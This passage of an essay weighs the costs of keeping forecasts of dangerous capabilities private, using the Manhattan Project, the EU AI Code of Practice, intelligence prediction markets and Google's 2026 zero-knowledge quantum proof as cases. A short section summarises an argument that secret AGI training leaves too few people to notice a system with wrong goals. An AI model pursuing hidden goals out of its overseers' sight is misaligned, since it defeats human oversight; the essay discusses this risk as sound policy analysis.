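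Secrecy had opposite effects on the two sides. If the German army had read the British forecast and believed it, it might have paid for more than a few small reactors. If the Americans had known of the German forecast, they would have lost their most urgent reason to hurry. Keeping a forecast private can slow rivals who would otherwise learn that a capability is closer than they think, but it can also speed up rivals who wrongly believe their competitor is close to it.

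The Americans learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November an Allied mission that had followed the troops into Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that there was no race.

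By then the project had another purpose, because the United States was still fighting Japan. The project had also already paid for most of what it needed. For example, 89% of the total cost of the largest uranium-separation plant went to building it, and the rest to running it.

A firm needs a 12.5% chance of winning a $400 billion prize to justify starting a $50 billion project. Once it has spent $40 billion, it needs only a 2.5% chance to justify spending the remaining $10 billion. News that would have kept it from starting may therefore not make it stop.

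A false alarm can start a race that a later correction doesn't end. Groves also had little reason to accept the correction early, since uncertainty about Germany's bomb program justified his budget. But a mistaken forecast doesn't explain the whole project. Until 1942 the United States and Germany were in similar positions, and preparing for a German bomb was reasonable given what the Americans knew.

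### How commercial AI differs

The physicists' secrecy worked in 1940 largely because of the war. Lawrence admitted that he would have opposed Breit's plan six months earlier, but he agreed to it as German troops pursued the defeated French army. It also helped that nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office. AI companies have no common enemy to make them trust each other, and they can announce results on their own websites.

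The MAUD Committee had to rely on a forecast because, as it acknowledged, nobody could test the main principle of a bomb on a small scale. AI developers can train a small model, see how it does, and sell it to help pay for a larger one. Rivals can study the models a company sells, though not those it keeps for internal use, so they usually depend less on forecasts than governments did in 1941. Silence about research is also harder to interpret now, because AI companies routinely hide their methods for commercial reasons.

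Leaks are probably harder to stop in AI than in the wartime bomb projects. Ord finds that key ideas leaked from the British and American projects within about two months to two years, despite wartime security, and guesses that companies in peacetime would do worse. AI researchers can also take what they know to a new employer, which a physicist at Los Alamos couldn't do.

Finally, a handful of officials decided whether each country would try to build a bomb, so one secret report could start or stall a programme. But AI companies raise money from many investors. If a private forecast convinced one investor that automated research was decades away, the company could ask another.

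## Ways to forecast in private, and what they cost

In 1940, a physicist with an alarming estimate could send it to a journal or to a government minister. Forecasters now have more options, including several that publish part of a forecast and withhold the rest. Most of these options hide less than they seem to, and the people they stop from seeing the forecast are often not the ones the forecaster is worried about.

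### A draft with a request attached

The mildest way to keep a forecast private is to ask readers not to pass it on. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (September 2020), Cotra invited comments on a long report about when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anyone with the link could read the report, but she asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

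She explained that the conclusions didn't represent the view of her employer, Open Philanthropy, and that many of the numbers were still changing. She wasn't trying to avoid a race. A graph on its own would also have hidden how unsure she was. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her model's estimate of the computation needed to train such a system spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, which means the top of the range is about ten thousand billion billion times the bottom.

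By the time of the interview, eight months after she shared the draft, she was discussing it on a public podcast. Her forecast was cautious, with a median of around 2050, and she had shared it with caveats. Kokotajlo used her spreadsheet to make a much more alarming forecast, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. He later led the work on *AI 2027*.

Requests like Cotra's can improve how people first see a forecast, but they can't keep it from a competitor. Their advantage is that anyone who gets a copy can check the work, as Kokotajlo did.

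### Estimates that only a regulator sees

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) contains the closest thing to an official duty to forecast dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk, they must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a time range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

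The estimate goes into the company's safety framework, and the European AI Office sees an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework. The company publishes at most a summary, from which it can remove commercially sensitive passages. METR (2025) published a template for these frameworks with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but doesn't take on this particular duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have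 another year to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Code singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automated AI research isn't one of them, though it is relevant to loss of control. A company could therefore automate its research without reaching any tier it had to give a date for. Companies also define their own tiers, and a company that wants to avoid awkward questions can give a late date. Officials would have trouble proving that the company didn't believe its own estimate.

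The AI Office can compare answers from several companies, which no outside forecaster can do. Publishing the average would let everyone benefit, but it could reveal one company's estimate when few companies are included, though a median would reveal less. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Suppose five companies file estimates and the Office publishes the average, 2029. If four of them share their estimates of 2029, 2029, 2030 and 2030, they can work out that the fifth estimated 2027.

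Estimates filed privately with a regulator do little to help rival companies trust each other. The regulator may learn that every company fears the same milestone in the same year, but the companies don't learn that their rivals share that fear.

### Forecasting on a classified network

During the 2010s, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own staff on a classified network. Thousands of people took part, several hundred of them regularly, and they traded with points instead of money.

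Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market's forecasts on the same questions. The market was more accurate. However, the reports described likelihood in words, so other experienced analysts had to guess what probabilities the writers meant. If a writer meant 60% by "likely" and the reader put down 80%, the reader's mistake counted against the report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, replied that the market's advantage wasn't yet proved, but accepted that even a small real improvement would easily justify spending millions.

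The market did worse against outsiders. The agencies also paid for a tournament in which members of the public answered geopolitical questions. In its third year, one way of combining the volunteers' answers was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market. Much of the gap may come from the method of combining answers. Still, access to secret reports evidently gave forecasters no great advantage. The public heard about a similar comparison in November 2013 because someone leaked it to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius.

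The market was accurate but not popular inside the government. The agencies struggled to work its forecasts into their reports, and by 2021 no American intelligence agency was running a forecasting tournament. Britain had started one, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. In its first year, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. They could use only public information, so a leak would reveal what the government was worried about but no secrets. Outsiders can't see the scores, so it's hard for them to judge its accuracy.

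A government could use such a platform to forecast when AI will automate research, and competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked the forecast. But the American experience suggests that a private forecast may fail even without a leak, because the officials who could act on it don't use it.

### Publishing part of a forecast

A forecaster can publish a conclusion without the methods behind it, as METR had to do for much of its work on Anthropic. Readers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

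Another option is to publish everything later. People who find flaws in software often tell the maker first and give it time to fix the problem. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the recommended practice is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before releasing the technical details. This works because the flaw is just as real after the delay, and because the fix marks the start of the waiting period. Forecasts, however, lose value as they wait. If someone expects a milestone in a year and waits six months to say so, half the warning time is gone, while a leading laboratory with its own data has lost nothing. Forecasts also have no obvious equivalent of the fix to determine when they should be published.

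Forecasters can also publish ranges instead of dates, though defenders and investors need different parts of a range. Gidney (2026), who designs quantum algorithms at Google, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he doesn't think a quantum computer able to break today's encryption is likely within years. But he puts the chance above 10%, and he thinks that is enough reason for people who work in security to act. Investors need the whole spread of dates, because their expected return depends on all of them.

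A forecaster could publish only the early end of their range, for example "at least a one-in-ten chance by the end of 2028". This would give defenders a date to plan around without giving enthusiasts a central estimate to put in a pitch to investors. Some readers would still mistake the early date for the most likely one, as many probably did with *AI 2027*.

### Proving a result without showing it

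Google tried a more ambitious kind of partial publication in 2026. About a year before he wrote his post, Gidney found a way to carry out quantum attacks with a tenth of the resources on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections.

In December 2025, before Google had announced its improvement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break encryption in actual use, if only to avoid helping adversaries. He added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". He was roughly right about Google, which had gone months without publishing its improvement, although Gidney says he is often months late in writing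 things up. A warning like Aaronson's could also lead readers to suspect that researchers were hiding progress if no new estimates appeared for a year, as Flerov did in 1942.

At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), published an estimate of how large a quantum computer the attack would need, but withheld the method. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits (its basic units) could break a key in minutes. Previous estimates had been nearly 20 times higher. They argued that people who overestimate the size of the machine needed will put off replacing their encryption, but that publishing the method in detail could help an attacker. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google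 had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

To show that it wasn't bluffing, Google used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Google's secret was a circuit, a list of operations for adding two points on an elliptic curve. This addition is the part of the attack that takes the most computation. Google wrote a public program that takes a circuit as hidden input, tries it on 9,024 random additions, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and operations. Cryptographic software then produced a short proof that the program had run to the end on some circuit Google had.

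The program derives the random additions from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that fails on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. A circuit that fails less often could pass, but the attack would still work.

The secret didn't last. The table lists circuits for the same step, with the number of Toffoli gates in each, the operations that take up most of a quantum computer's time.

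| 2026 | Circuit | Qubits (error-corrected) | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Google's smaller secret circuit | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| April | Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 |
| June | Schrottenloher's public circuit | 1,192 | About 2.4 million |
| July | Best entry in a public contest | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

First, Trail of Bits forged a proof by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program that let a circuit skip the gate counter and erase qubits in ways no quantum computer could. The program certified an impossible circuit with no Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues fixed the bugs in a second version of their paper, and their result still stands. But for two weeks, a valid proof had shown only that someone had either a good circuit or a way to exploit the program. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to software and the people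 who write it. The bugs were found because Google had published the checking program.

On June 1, Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the secret circuit and published the full details in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The published circuit uses slightly more qubits and slightly fewer gates. Gidney says the main ideas were already in his team's earlier papers on another problem, and that he and his colleagues knew this. They hadn't expected the circuit to stay secret through the end of the year.

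*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, competed to shrink the circuit. Entries were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates, and by July 26 the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task, so the comparison is loose. A version adapted to the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, which is still below Google's figures.

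According to Gidney, Google's paper directly caused the contest. This is unusually good evidence that an announcement without a method can attract competitors and speed up dangerous work. But entering the contest took very few resources, and the target was a program anyone could test, neither of which is true of automating AI research.

Gidney concludes that Google should simply have published. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, knowing that a solution exists can help others find one, and a ruthless government can learn from a proof whose staff to threaten. In April, Aaronson had also doubted in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the proof would help for long. He had been tempted to compare Google's choice with the secret British calculation of 1940, but the security experts he most respects disagreed, telling him that their field had decades of experience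 with this question and that the answer is to publish.

These proofs have limited use for AI forecasts because they can establish that a circuit passes a test today, but not that AI will automate research in 2028. A company might one day prove that a hidden model had reached some score, but that would be a demonstration with the company's name attached rather than a forecast.

Private forecasters could build a public record without revealing their predicted dates in advance. Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later, which showed that he had known the law when he published the anagram. A forecaster can similarly publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that practically no other file would produce. Once the predicted date has passed, the forecaster releases the file and anyone can check that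 it matches the hash. The file should also contain some random text, because otherwise a rival could hash "2027", "2028" and so on until one matched. A dishonest forecaster could publish hashes for ten different dates and release only the file with the right one, so someone would have to keep a register of who had published which hashes.

### When one group can publish for everyone

Google urged other teams to withhold their circuits, but Schrottenloher published anyway, following the older practice of making such results fully reproducible. A single group can end any agreement to keep a forecast or a method private in this way. The unilateralist's curse, which worried Cotra when she was planning her grants, makes this more likely than it sounds.

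Suppose five groups have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do slightly more harm than good. Each group judges independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the discovery is published about two times in three. With ten groups, it is published 89% of the time. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because the outcome depends on whichever group most overestimates the benefit of publishing.

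Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by following the majority. If the five groups voted, at least three would have to be wrong for the discovery to become public, and the chance of that is about 6%. The groups would first have to know about each other, and companies doing secret research usually don't.

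The calculation assumes that publishing is a mistake. If publishing is beneficial, a lone publisher helps everyone, and letting any one group veto publication gives control to the most fearful group. Publishing may well be beneficial in the quantum case. The security experts Aaronson consulted favoured it, and Gidney came to agree with them. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both Google's paper and the paper about the public contest. So it would be unfair to call Schrottenloher a reckless exception.

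AI forecasts are harder to keep private than circuits because hundreds of people can make a reasonable estimate from public data, and the least worried among them will publish. If careful forecasters kept their forecasts private, the public would mostly hear from careless ones and from companies with something to sell.

### Errors and insiders

Private forecasts also have fewer readers to find their mistakes. If each reader has an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular error, ten readers have a 40% chance of catching it, and a hundred have a 99% chance. Real readers tend to notice and miss the same errors, especially if they work in the same office, so the small group probably does even worse. An undetected error in a private forecast can do a lot of damage, because the few people who see the forecast are often the ones making decisions.

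Those people also gain an advantage over others. An official who sees in March that a company expects to pass a risk tier by the summer could buy shares in its chip supplier, or take a job there. The quantum paper raises a similar problem. One of its authors works for the foundation behind Ethereum, so someone close to one cryptocurrency knew about the threat before holders of the others did. The paper includes a statement about financial conflicts of interest, but that helps only if readers eventually see it.

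### The case against training AGI in secret

The most serious drawback of privacy is that the public loses its say. Kokotajlo made this argument in "Training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical", published in April 2025, about two weeks after *AI 2027*. He expected that, by default, the first company to train artificial general intelligence would keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research. He thought this would be unsafe because only a small group inside the company could notice if the system had the wrong goals, while most people qualified to help wouldn't know it existed. He also thought it would be unethical because a few executives, perhaps with a few officials, would be taking a risk on everyone's behalf and could end up with enormous power.

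The usual objection to openness is that it speeds up rivals and uses up the lead that would have let a careful company slow down. Gidney's point about threats also applies, because spies can learn from an announcement exactly where to look.

This objection is strong against publishing methods but weaker against publishing what a system can do, what goals its developer tried to give it, and why the developer thinks it is safe. Outside experts could make good use of that information, and the leading rivals, who are already trying to build the same thing, would mostly learn that they are behind. That could still tempt a close rival to cut corners, but so could the rumours that spread when a company tries to keep that information secret.

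If a company tells only a regulator that it expects to automate its research next spring, the regulator can prepare, but voters and legislators can't object until the company has done it. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold could also quietly change the promise when it privately forecasts that the threshold is close. The benefits of secrecy seem unlikely to outweigh these harms when a forecast names no company and contains no methods.

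### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings below are rough judgements for a forecast about automated AI research. "Coordination value" means how much the arrangement helps rivals and governments agree on limits.

| Arrangement | Feasibility signal to rivals | Coordination value | Can outsiders check it? | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Weak for a bare date, stronger with the evidence | High | Yes | Nothing left to leak |
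| Draft with a request not to spread it | Same as publication | Moderate | Yes, if they get a copy | Very high |
| Estimate filed with a regulator | None unless it leaks | Low between rivals, higher for the regulator | No | Moderate, and higher if officials publish averages |
| Closed government platform | None unless it leaks | Low | No | Moderate |
| Conclusion without methods | Moderate | High if readers trust the source | Only partly | Moderate, because rivals can infer some methods |
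| Delayed release | None until release | Low until release | Yes, but late | Grows with the delay |
| Early end of the range only | Weak | Moderate | Only partly | Low |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a result | Strong | Moderate | Yes for the result, no for the method | High, judging by Google's two months |
| Sealed forecast, opened later | None until opened | None until opened | Yes, but only afterwards | Low |
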